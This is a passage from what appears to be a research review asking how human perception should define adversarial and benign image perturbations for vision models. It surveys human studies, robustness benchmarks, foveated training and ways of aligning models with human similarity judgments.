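The researchers would count an attack as imperceptible only if the data showed that average ratings of real and altered images differed by less than 0.2 points. None of the six attacks met this standard, with gaps ranging from 1.1 to 2.7 points. The attack that fooled the target network most often, 92% of the time, was also the easiest for people to spot, while the hardest to spot succeeded only 8% of the time.

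Participants didn't see the original photograph beside the altered one, so they were judging whether an image looked real, not whether two images looked the same. One attack, ACA, creates a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original. People might accept such a picture as real but easily notice the difference if they saw both.

Their standard for "real" also shifted. Real photographs had average ratings of 0.92 to 1.03 in four experiments but only 0.59 and 0.72 in the other two, although all the photographs came from the same collection. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the more convincing fakes in those two experiments made people less sure about all the pictures. The experiments also had different participants, which could explain some of the change. Raina and colleagues' results suggested a similar effect, in which people were more willing to call generated pictures the "same"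 when others were obviously wrong.

Automatic substitutes for these participants worked poorly. Several common image-quality measures together ranked the most visible attack as the best. GPT-4o, an older vision-language model, was a better substitute overall, but it recognised only 29% of the images from the least visible attack as altered.

### Are more human-like models harder to attack?

If human-like vision made models robust, models with higher scores for human likeness should resist attacks better. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with 118 models and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library of tests for vision models. Some benchmarks compare models with primate brain recordings, some compare them with human behaviour, and others measure performance on engineering tasks such as recognising distorted images.

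The researchers attacked the models with perturbation budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. They kept these far below the usual 8/255 for small images to avoid reducing every model's accuracy to zero. They then averaged each model's scores within each group of benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Most variation in robust accuracy explained | Budgets with a significant link |
|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 13% | All three |
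| Human behaviour | 7.1% | Smallest only |
| Engineering tasks | 27% | Two smallest |

These links are weak, but some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better. Models tended to be more robust if they matched brain responses to textures, or if they identified objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. But many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets.

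Comparing 106 benchmarks at three budgets gave 318 correlations, about 16 of which would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. Chance is less likely to produce several strong correlations that all involve texture or shape. But these correlations don't show that human-like vision causes robustness. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks with stronger adversarial training relied more on shape, so adversarial training may improve both robustness and human-likeness scores.

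The results may be mixed because the benchmarks assume different human observers. Robust accuracy assumes an observer whose label never changes within the perturbation budget, an assumption that Bartoldson and colleagues' results call into question at larger budgets. A behavioural benchmark may instead reward a model for making the same mistakes as people who saw a distorted picture for 200 milliseconds. A model could therefore do well on one and badly on the other.

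That is probably part of the explanation, but the benchmarks also differ in their images, tasks and scoring, and Hoak and colleagues' comparison can't separate these causes. Scores can disagree even when the observer doesn't change. In Geirhos and colleagues' data, Noisy Student ranked first on accuracy but 45th on error consistency, with the same people and images used for both. To isolate the observer's effect, researchers would need to keep the images, models and scoring the same and vary only, say, the viewing time or the instructions.

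### Do attacks change the parts people rely on?

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used another kind of human standard, a map of the parts of an image that people find useful for recognising the object. The maps came from ClickMe, a large project in which participants marked these parts. People tended to pick out the faces of animals, the fronts and wheels of cars, and the cockpits and wings of aeroplanes. Nearly 200,000 training images had these maps.

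The researchers tested 283 networks on 1,000 other images, searching for the smallest perturbation to each image that would change the network's label. They then measured how closely the perturbation's location matched the human map, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, generally needed larger perturbations (correlation 0.70), but those perturbations matched the human maps less well (correlation −0.53). One network with 89.6% accuracy had an average match of −0.15, while another with 79.0% accuracy averaged 0.38.

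Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to use the regions in the ClickMe maps. A ResNet-50 trained this way needed an average perturbation of 14.7 to change its label, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained version, but it was 14% more accurate on ordinary images. Attacks on these networks also matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network. The researchers trained and scored the networks with the same kind of map, so the better match partly confirms that the training worked. But the networks had not just memorised the maps, because the test images were new. *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* (Feng, Linsley and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off and finds that both adversarial training and training with the maps improve it.

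Linsley and colleagues argue that an attack on the parts of an image people use would also affect people, and so would be easier to detect. The maps alone can't show this, because a perturbation could be confined to a monkey's face and still be too small for anyone to see. Gaziv and colleagues asked people to label altered images, which gave more direct evidence that attacks on some networks can affect people.

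### Human-level under which conditions?

Whether a model falls short of "human-level" performance can depend on how researchers combine people's answers. In DistortBench, three imaging specialists and 18 vision-language models had to identify both the type and strength of a distortion without seeing the original image. The researchers had applied the distortions themselves, so they could score people and models against the same known answers. The best model was right 61.9% of the time, which was better than the specialists' individual average of 60.2% but worse than their majority vote, at 65.7%.

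The 65.7% figure excludes 23 of the 256 images, on which the specialists gave three different answers. Counting those images as wrong lowers the majority vote's accuracy to 59.8%, below the best model's score. Goyal and colleagues describe the gap between people and models as indicative rather than conclusive. Even that may overstate the evidence, since there were only three specialists and the model's score was based on 13,500 images instead of 256.

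Benchmark designers do pay attention to these choices. Geirhos and colleagues gave the exact viewing time and distance, explained their reasons and discussed how more time might help people. In their abstract, they write that the best models exceed "human feedforward performance" on most of the tests, which at least implies brief viewing. But in their closing summary they drop this qualification and write that these models match or exceed "human accuracies". Hoak and colleagues keep the word "feedforward" when they cite the result, but Linsley and colleagues write that large self-attention networks are "as robust to non-adversarial image perturbations as humans are", without saying how long those humans had to look. The conditions are usually in the methods section, so readers can miss them when a later paper summarizes the result in a sentence.

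Designers can also argue that a single human standard is good enough for many images. People rarely disagree about what a clear photograph shows if they have unlimited time to look at it. Even for VisAlign's cropped and corrupted images, agreement between people was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When workers saw the same image twice, the agreement between their two answers was 0.91. Lee and colleagues had excluded workers who misidentified obvious objects, which probably raised both figures, but the results still suggest that people share a fairly stable standard for naming familiar animals.

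This defence is weaker for harder questions. The three DistortBench specialists also had no stated time limit, but their agreement on the type and strength of a distortion was only 0.46.

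## What makes a perturbation adversarial or benign when human perception varies?

Benchmark designers have to decide which changes to an image should leave a model's answer the same before they can count a changed answer as an error. These changes are *benign perturbations*. Whether a change is benign or adversarial depends on a standard of correctness, and researchers don't share one, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues noted in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018).

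### Four definitions in use

Each of the common definitions leaves a question open.

| An adversarial change must | Open question |
|---|---|
| Stay within a pixel budget | Does every change that small preserve the right answer? |
| Be imperceptible to people | To whom, looking where and for how long? |
| Leave the human label unchanged | Could anyone then fool a person? |
| Cause a mistake about a fact | What fact settles what an altered picture shows? |

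Elsayed and colleagues defended the last definition because they wanted to find out whether adversarial images could fool people. If an attack had to be imperceptible, no attack on people could exist, since changing a person's answer means changing what they perceive. The same problem arises if a mistake is defined as any departure from human judgment, because people can't depart from their own judgment. For some tasks the right answer clearly doesn't depend on people. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, even if someone in a hurry says it is prime.

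The correct label is harder to define for an altered photograph. It probably no longer shows any real scene, so there may be no fact about what it depicts. Elsayed and colleagues therefore used the label of the unaltered photograph, which they assumed a "no-limit human", a viewer with unlimited time, would also give the altered one.

This was a reasonable choice for their experiment, in which everyone saw the images briefly, because an unhurried viewer could show that the hurried ones were wrong. But by this standard, the unhurried viewer can never be wrong. If an altered picture of a cat looks like a dog to people however long they look, the standard implies that the picture now shows a dog.

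### Where a pixel budget fails

A pixel budget avoids these puzzles, but it forbids some harmless changes and allows some harmful ones. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel. People would hardly notice, but wherever black meets white, the shift changes a pixel by the full 255 steps.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares two altered copies of a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise that people can't see. Both changes have the same overall size, 19 on the root-sum-of-squares measure that Gaziv and colleagues used. A model that treats all changes of that size alike will either miss the pineapple or respond to the invisible noise.

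The usual limit of 8/255 is much tighter, but it doesn't guarantee that a change is invisible. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people trying to spot altered images succeeded more than 80% of the time at 8/255 and most of the time at 4/255, but did poorly with smaller changes. The limit also doesn't always preserve the image's class. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within 8/255 that made a model classify a house as a road, or the sea as a mountain. The researchers looked through the successful attacks and found that the changes quite often altered what people saw in a similar way.

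A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Suppose a measure always placed an image closer to every image with the same correct label than to any image with a different one. A program could then correctly label any new image by finding the nearest labelled example. Building such a measure would therefore require solving the recognition problem that the robustness test was meant to examine.

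### When the class changes and the model doesn't

Most research on adversarial images is about changes that alter a model's answer when they shouldn't. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) instead examines *invariance-based* adversarial examples, in which the correct class changes but the model's answer stays the same.

To make these pictures, the researchers built a network that discards nothing until its final step. It converts a photograph into as many numbers as the photograph has pixel values, then uses only 1,000 of them to choose among 1,000 categories. The researchers combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the rest from another, then ran the network backwards to get a picture. The picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. They got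 similar results with a standard network by gradually adjusting the pixels.

The late-stage metamers that Feather and colleagues made mostly looked like noise to people, whereas these images looked like recognisable objects of the wrong class. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that a single image can count as both types of failure, depending on the starting image. Suppose a model labels a picture of a dog "cat". If the starting image is an ordinary dog photograph that the model gets right, the label has changed when it should have stayed the same. If it is a photograph of a cat, the model has kept the label "cat" even though the animal is now a dog.

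Tramèr and colleagues used handwritten digits to test whether such changes could fit inside a perturbation budget. For each digit, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, then changed the original to resemble it as closely as the budget permitted. One of the researchers also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

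| How the researchers altered the digit | Digits that changed label for people |
|---|---|
| Not altered | 0% |
| A few pixels by any amount (typically 25) | 55% |
| Any pixel by up to 0.3 of the full range, by program | 21% |
| The same limit, by hand | 26% |
| Any pixel by up to 0.4 of the full range, by program | 37% |
| The same limit, by hand | 88% |

They showed these images to a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of ordinary test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof was correct, but it also covered changes that made people see a different digit.

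Training for robustness made this problem worse. Among the digits that the program had successfully changed within the 0.3 limit, an ordinary network agreed with people's new label 33% of the time, and an adversarially trained network never did. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that robust networks can rely on features that are hard to disturb but have little to do with what a digit is. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit in this dataset is an 8, and it survives large perturbations. Ordinary test digits don't reveal the problem because the clue usually works on them.

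A limit of 0.4 is about 13 times 8/255, the usual limit for small colour photographs, so these results don't show that 8/255 is too large. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that digits can be a poor choice for studying attacks, but digits were the only images on which networks had become robust to large changes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies very large changes that leave a network confident in its original label. It notes that researchers haven't measured how people's answers change as such perturbations grow.

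### Attacked photographs that no longer fit their labels

For small colour photographs, the best evidence comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who, as noted earlier, estimated that people would give the original label about 90% of the time. Their most robust network correctly labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under attack. Three members of the research team then labelled the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong, working at their own pace and rating their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an older vision-language model, also labelled these images.

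The researchers called an image *valid* if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, such as labeling the image a dog when the original showed a horse. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object of the original class.

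If an attack changes an image of a horse so that it looks like a dog, a model that answers "dog" may be correct, but the benchmark counts the answer as wrong. After removing such invalid images, Bartoldson and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 79.49% for their network and 96.46% for people.

Both human figures are rough. They assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, but people were never shown those images. People also mislabeled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the other 2,629 images, so the attack didn't cause every error. But the changes were designed to fool the network, and changes designed to fool people might do so more often.

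Progress on the benchmark has been slow. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (July 2026) reviewed 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, and the best had a robust accuracy of 75.28%. That model used a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), applied after training, to make the network more robust. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right about invalid images, researchers should compare the 75.28% with a ceiling of around 90% instead of 100%. People would still see the original object in about 15% of the images where the network doesn't.

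### Undetectable steps can add up

Benchmark designers might instead require a model to give the same answer for any two images that people can't tell apart, but this requirement can be impossible to satisfy.

Suppose a photograph of a dog changes into a cat over 100 steps, each too small for noisy human vision to detect reliably. If sensitivity (d′) to each step is 0.1, an invented value, and the steps add up along a single line, someone who has to choose the more cat-like of two neighbouring pictures will be right about 53% of the time. For pictures 30 steps apart, d′ is 3 and the person will be right about 98% of the time.

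Suppose a series of pictures changes from a dog to a cat in steps too small for people to see. A model that must give the same answer to every indistinguishable pair has to call picture 2 "dog" because picture 1 is a dog, then picture 3 because of picture 2, and so on until it calls the cat a dog. People don't meet this requirement, since their answers switch from "dog" to "cat" somewhere in the series. Indistinguishable pairs therefore don't divide images into separate groups whose members all look the same.

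Robust accuracy mostly avoids the problem because it considers only images close to each test photograph, and most test photographs are far from the point where people would switch labels. It also helps to treat the difference between two images as a matter of degree. Gilmer and colleagues suggest measuring it by the probability that a viewer can distinguish an altered image from the original, since some attackers would benefit from making a change harder to notice, even if it could still be noticed.

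### A definition that includes the viewing conditions

The same approach works for labels. The notation here is new and doesn't come from the works discussed. Let c stand for the observer conditions, and let P_c(y | x) be the share of people who give answer y to image x under those conditions. The effect of a perturbation δ on people is

Δ_c = ½ Σ |P_c(y | x + δ) − P_c(y | x)|

The sum runs over all possible answers. Halving it makes Δ_c range from 0, when the shares stay the same, to 1, when the two sets of answers don't overlap. A perturbation is *benign under c* if Δ_c is at most a small tolerance τ, such as 0.05.

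A model then makes a sensitivity error under c if a perturbation that is benign under c makes it change a correct answer. It makes an invariance error if most people switch to a new answer but the model keeps the old one.

Suppose someone adds faint grey marks to a 30 speed limit sign, partly closing the open side of the 3 so that it looks a little like an 8. Some pixels change by 40/255, so a test that limits each pixel's change to 8/255 would exclude this change.

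| Observer conditions | Answers to the original | Answers to the altered sign | Δ_c | Benign at τ = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried viewer reads the number | 98% "30", 1% "80", 1% other | 97% "30", 2% "80", 1% other | 0.01 | Yes |
| Driver glances for 200 ms with the sign 10° from the centre of gaze | 80% "30", 10% "80", 10% other | 55% "30", 35% "80", 10% other | 0.25 | No |
| Viewer compares the sign with the original, side by side | 4% "different", 96% "same" | 90% "different", 10% "same" | 0.86 | No |

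The marks are benign for the unhurried viewer, who sees them and still reads "30", but many drivers misread the sign. The viewer comparing signs side by side spots the marks easily, but their answer doesn't indicate which number the sign shows.

This definition also allows for attacks on people. By the unhurried viewer's standard, the marks have fooled many of the drivers.

Under this definition, researchers may need the same people to judge both versions of an image, because if half the viewers switch from "dog" to "cat" and the other half switch from "cat" to "dog", the shares stay the same even though everyone has changed their mind. Measuring a change in one answer's share to within 5 percentage points also takes many people, roughly 770 for each version when opinion is evenly split and different people see the two versions. Finally, researchers always have to compare an altered image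 with the original rather than with the previous step, because each step in the dog-to-cat series might be benign while the whole series is not.

### Choosing the conditions

The simplest rule is to choose one observer for every test, such as the unhurried viewer. This makes scores comparable across models, and it sensibly counts reading the road sign as "80" as an error. But the choice of observer is partly arbitrary. If the chosen observer saw the sign for only 200 milliseconds at the edge of vision, the marks would no longer be benign.

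Another rule is to call a change benign only if it is benign under *all* conditions. This can make the test easier for models, because the side-by-side comparison rules out almost any visible change. The marks on the sign would not count as benign, so a model that read "80" would face no penalty. The rule leaves mainly changes that people can't detect even when they look for them. Those are the least controversial changes to require a model to ignore, but attackers can use many others.

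A third option is to use the conditions in which people will see the image. Security researchers already describe attacks with a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants and can do. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Hamin (2026) sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Gilmer and colleagues add who will see the input and what those people will tolerate.

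| Attack | Who looks | What the attacker has to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Viewers who want the stream to work | The fight, though obvious cropping is fine |
| Posting compromising images of someone past a social media filter | Other users, who are neither helping nor resisting the attacker | The victim's recognisable identity |
| Wearing a disguise to get past a face-recognition blacklist | Guards watching for suspicious behaviour | A mostly uncovered face that looks real |
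| Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Nobody | Nothing |

None of these attacks requires an image that people can't tell from an original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system where an attacker would need such an image and found no compelling example. In the case of a stop sign, the standard example at the time, an attacker who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over. They add that whether people notice a change depends on how much time they have to look and whether they have a reason to look for it.

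*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* argues that small perturbations can still be the more dangerous ones when people are monitoring a system, because a human operator might notice a change of 8/255 but miss a smaller one. This argument applies only if someone is watching, and an operator with hundreds of images to check may notice less than a volunteer looking for alterations.

The weakness of this third rule is that it can make people's mistakes part of the standard. If 60% of drivers misread the altered sign, a model that also misread it would match the majority, but nobody would want a car to use it. The conditions of use show which changes an attacker could get past people, but not which answer is correct.

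To decide whether a model's answer is wrong, it can be better to use a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's perception. For example, if the road authority set a speed limit at 30, the limit is 30 whatever anyone sees on the sign. Jacobsen and colleagues used an even clearer case, in which a network classified points by which of two spheres they lay on, one with ten times the radius of the other. After training, the network had 100% accuracy, but the researchers could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its classification. Since a point's distance from the center determines the correct answer, they didn't need a human judge to know that the network was wrong.

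But a fact about the world is a fair standard only if the image still contains enough evidence of it. In Bartoldson and colleagues' ambiguous images, the original photograph may have shown a horse, but we can't expect people or models to see the horse once the attack has removed it. Someone still has to judge whether enough evidence remains, and for everyday photographs that usually means asking people who have plenty of time to look.

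### Do networks accept far too many images?

Salvatore and colleagues ask how large a set of images a network would confidently put in a class such as "cat", rather than which changes people would ignore. They call this set the network's *perceptual manifold* and include every image that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. They sample it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network is confident.

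They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. One of their measures is the participation ratio:

dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the images along one direction. If images vary equally in ten directions and in no others, the ratio is 10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the largest possible ratio is 3,072. The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A different method gave about 20 for the photographs.

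Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because the set of images a network assigns to a class spreads out in nearly every direction. Such a set comes close to every possible image, so a small change to a picture of a dog can always produce one the network calls a cat. In a simplified model that represents the set as a randomly placed ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid went from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

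The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional sets, and the researchers found this pattern across 18 networks, though the most robust still had a ratio of about 250. Almost all the samples looked like noise, but a few classes with unusually low ratios in the most robust networks produced recognisable animals, including a deer from a set with a ratio of 80. The pattern doesn't prove that fewer dimensions make a network robust, because adversarial training might cause both.

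The comparison with people is indirect because the figures of 10 and 20 describe photographs in a data set, not all the images that people would accept as a cat. People also accept drawings, silhouettes and grainy copies, and with gaze fixed they accept even more. In Broderick and colleagues' experiment, viewers couldn't tell a photograph from copies that preserved only about one number for every three pixels. The images that look identical to *one* photograph can therefore vary in a huge number of ways, and images that only keep the same label can vary in more.

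The participation ratio gives little weight to small variations, so including these images might not raise the human figure by much. For example, if photographs of cats varied equally in ten directions, adding random noise with the same total variance as the photographs would raise the ratio from 10 to only about 40. Drawings and other unusual pictures could raise it further, but nobody has measured by how much.

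The human figure should also depend on observer conditions. It would probably be larger for images at the edge of vision than for those people look at directly, and larger for naming an animal than for spotting a difference, so a gap between 20 and 3,060 doesn't measure how far networks are from people. But a varying human boundary doesn't make the networks match people, because most of their samples look like static, and it is hard to imagine viewing conditions under which 90% of people would freely call static a cat.

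To measure the human side properly, researchers would have to sample images that people accept under stated conditions and calculate the same ratio. Kamao and colleagues' search for human metamers could be a starting point, though it tested discrimination instead of naming.

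## What should models match?

A driver who glances at the altered speed limit sign may read "80", while a passenger with time to look reads "30". An engineer building the car's camera system has to decide whether it should match either reading. The research suggests five possible targets: an unhurried person's label, the answers of people with the same limits as the model, the whole pattern of human answers across conditions, human judgments of similarity, and the facts.

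### An unhurried person's label

People who can look straight at a picture for as long as they like are a sensible standard for models on most labelling tasks. Crowding and badly aimed glances hardly affect their answers, and they mostly agree about familiar objects.

The target has to be the label they give, and not the differences they can detect, because extra time affects the two in opposite ways. Signal detection theory shows how quickly detection can improve. If someone looks at two images n times, and the random variation in their vision is independent from look to look, their sensitivity grows as

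d′ₙ = d′₁ × √n

If d′ is 0.2 for a single look, a person choosing between the two images is right about 56% of the time. After 100 looks, d′ is 2 and they are right about 92% of the time. With enough looks, a viewer can therefore detect almost any difference hidden by noise, but not one that the cones discarded. If a test didn't count a model's changed answer as an error whenever people could detect a difference between the images, it would miss most of the errors worth catching. People's labels, by contrast, usually become more reliable with time, as when the driver takes a second look and reads "30".

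Some of Bartoldson and colleagues' attacked images can still mislead people however long they look. Extra time also doesn't replace expertise. Someone who has never studied moths won't identify the species by staring at one, so this target still has to specify whose label counts.

### People with the same limits

A model that processes the whole image sharply has an advantage over someone looking at the dog's nose. Giving the model human-like visual limits makes the comparison fairer, and some researchers think these limits could also make models robust. A network that has to recognise both sharp and degraded versions of an object might learn not to rely on fragile details. Pramod and Deza (2026) review this idea in *Foveation*, whose title refers to the concentration of sharp vision at the centre of gaze.

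Pramod and Deza describe a 2017 experiment in which Brian Cheung and co-workers let a network rearrange how it sampled the image. The network came to sample the centre finely and the surround coarsely, and it recognised objects better than a network with uniform sampling. But the advantage disappeared when the uniform network trained on images at several resolutions. The benefit may have come from training at different resolutions, which doesn't require a centre of gaze.

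In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) tested R-Blur, a program that first adds random noise to a photograph to imitate the irregular firing of the eye's light-sensitive cells. It then makes a colour copy and a grey copy, blurs both increasingly with distance from a chosen gaze point, and mixes them so that colour fades towards the edge. The gaze point was random during training. For testing, a second network that predicts where people look chose five gaze points, and the researchers averaged the classifier's scores over them.

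The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. The attacks either changed each pixel value by at most about 2/255 or limited the overall size of the change. The corruptions were ordinary problems such as fog, snow and image compression.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% |
| R-Warp, which samples more densely near the gaze point | 67.7% | 32.5% | 2.2% |
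| VOneBlock, with a first stage modelled on V1 | 68.7% | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% |

R-Blur did best on corrupted photographs and raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 17.2%. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about ten percentage points, roughly as much as adversarial training did, and adversarial training was more than twice as accurate under attack. The comparison under attack favours adversarial training because its network was trained on very similar attacks.

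When Shah and Raj removed parts of R-Blur one at a time, losing the noise did the most damage, followed by losing the gaze-dependent blur. Heavy blur across the whole picture helped only slightly. The most useful part was therefore unrelated to the centre of gaze, although varying the blur across the picture also helped.

Training networks on more realistic peripheral images has given mixed results. Pramod and Deza report that Anne Harrington and co-workers, in their 2024 work on COCO-Periph, used pictures that a texture model had altered to imitate crowding. The training helped networks detect objects but not classify them, and it protected them better against geometric distortions than against noise-like ones.

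### Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

An attack program usually calculates which small pixel changes would raise a network's error fastest. A defence can disrupt that calculation without making the network more robust, so researchers also need to test it with attacks adapted to it.

Shah and Raj made several such checks. They kept the random noise constant so that it couldn't interfere with the attack, and ran up to 100 rounds of adjustment. They also averaged ten calculations in each round and tried an approximation that skipped R-Blur when calculating the changes. The attack hardly improved after 25 rounds, and neither the averaging nor the approximation made it more successful.

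However, Shah and Raj chose the gaze points using the unattacked photographs and kept them fixed. In real use, a model would have to choose where to look from the attacked image, and they didn't test whether an attacker could draw its gaze away from the object.

They did calculate *certified accuracy*, the share of images for which a statistical guarantee rules out any successful attack up to a given size. The calculation used fixed gaze points, such as the centre and corners, so an attacker couldn't redirect the model's gaze. A network trained with the blur but without the noise still had more than half the certified accuracy of the full version, which suggests that some of the blur's benefit is real. But the guarantees covered changes of overall size 0.5 or 1.0, while Gaziv and colleagues, using the same measure and image size, allowed changes of up to 30 when they altered what people saw.

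Other gains have shrunk under stronger tests. Pramod and Deza cite the work behind R-Warp as evidence that foveation improves robustness, but R-Warp's accuracy was only 2.2% in Shah and Raj's tests. Those tests used different settings, so they weren't an exact replication.

In *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Bansal and Kancharla trained networks with a penalty taken from a model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255, their network classified 35% of images correctly under a ten-step attack and 23% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. The best robust models reach about 75% on this benchmark.

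Bansal and Kancharla also report 48% accuracy for an ImageNet network attacked with changes of up to 4/255, compared with 43% for their baseline. The baseline figure is surprisingly high, since Shah and Raj's standard network fell to 0% with changes of about 1/255. Either the baseline already had some protection or the attack was much weaker, so the five-point gain is hard to interpret.

Training a network to match human brain responses can also improve its robustness. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned Models*. Networks matched to later visual areas relied less on fine detail and more on both coarse detail and a middle range that people use to recognise objects. But imposing either preference directly, by filtering images or adding noise to chosen levels of detail, did not make networks more robust.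 Together with the small benefit that Shah and Raj found from uniform blur, this suggests that discouraging a network from using fine detail isn't enough to make it robust.

Even a robust foveated network may not match people. Shah and Raj didn't compare their networks' answers with those of people looking at the same points, and blur is a poor imitation of peripheral vision. In *SideEye*, Fridman, Reimer and colleagues (2017) describe the real loss of information as far more complex than blur. They trained a network to show what someone can see from a given gaze point. In one of their examples, a pedestrian disappears from peripheral view when the viewer looks at a car's centre console.

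Knowing when a driver would miss a pedestrian could help someone design a dashboard, but the car's own camera should still detect the pedestrian. Pramod and Deza likewise advise against copying the eye's uneven resolution for its own sake. They recommend finding out which tasks it helps with and why.

### The whole pattern of human answers

Researchers could require a model to predict how human answers vary with gaze, time, task and person, rather than match a single observer. A model that always reads the altered speed limit sign as "30" matches the unhurried viewer well but misses the marks' effect on drivers. Testing it under both the unhurried viewer's and the drivers' conditions would reveal this failure.

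Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a way to decide when a model is close enough. Alan Turing's original test asked whether a machine's behaviour could pass for a person's. The new version also compares the model's internal responses with brain recordings, and it uses the differences between individuals as the yardstick. Researchers choose a measure of distance, M, and calculate two sets of distances:

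between individuals: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of people or animals

between the model and individuals: M(X_m, Xᵢ) for every person or animal

Each X is a set of responses to the same images. The model passes if the two sets don't differ significantly in a statistical test and the model's distances aren't systematically larger, as measured by a summary such as the average.

The second requirement matters when there are few people. Suppose the distances between three people are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and the model's distances from them are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. The model is further from each person than any two people are from each other, but with so few distances a standard rank-based test gives a P value of 0.10, which isn't significant. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can make the test too easy to pass, and recommend checking whether the agreement between individuals keeps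 rising as researchers collect more data.

For some recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, models already agree with the animals about 90% as well as the animals agree with each other. Feather and colleagues conclude that the field needs harder benchmarks. They say the match covers the first 200 milliseconds of visual processing, so it is little evidence of how well models match longer viewing. The best models do much worse on recordings from a frontal area of the monkey brain and on human brain responses to sound.

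A model can also pass without capturing the differences between people. Suppose three people rate the similarity of two pictures as 10, 20 and 30. Their ratings differ from one another by 13.3 points on average, but a model that answers 20 differs from them by an average of only 6.7. Feather and colleagues compare this to the wisdom of crowds. They suggest a stricter standard for models that claim to explain individual variation, in which different versions of the model must vary as individuals do.

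The test doesn't prescribe gaze positions, attention or instructions, so researchers would have to vary those themselves. For example, five gaze positions, four viewing times and three tasks make 60 combinations. If different people judge each version of an image, fairly precise estimates require 770 people per combination, or 46,200 answers for one version of one image. Reusing the same people would reduce the number of participants needed.

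The bigger problem for engineers is that this target rewards a model for making human mistakes. Feather and colleagues point out that researchers generally don't consider a model brain-like if it performs far better than people, because the difference is easy to spot. That makes sense for a scientific model of the brain. But Feather and colleagues don't treat the brain as the upper limit of intelligence, and their argument doesn't require a self-driving car to misread signs as often as human drivers do.

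### Similarity at several levels

The label "dog" doesn't indicate that a dog is more like a fish than like a chair. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* that vision models capture similarities between dog breeds fairly well but capture these broader relationships poorly. Their method, AligNet, is meant to teach models both.

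They started with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who had each seen sets of three objects and picked the odd one out. They adjusted a large "teacher" network to fit these answers and an estimate of people's uncertainty. The teacher then judged ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs, and the researchers trained other networks to reproduce its judgments by reducing

loss = Σ p·log(p/q)

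For each of the three possible pairs in a set, p is the teacher's probability that the pair is the most alike and q is the other network's. If the teacher gives the three pairs from a dog, a fish and a chair probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a network with the same probabilities has a loss of zero. A network that gives all three pairs equal probabilities has a loss of 0.30, and one that gives the correct pair 0.98 and the others 0.01 each has a loss of 0.59. The method therefore penalises overconfidence even when the network's first choice is correct.

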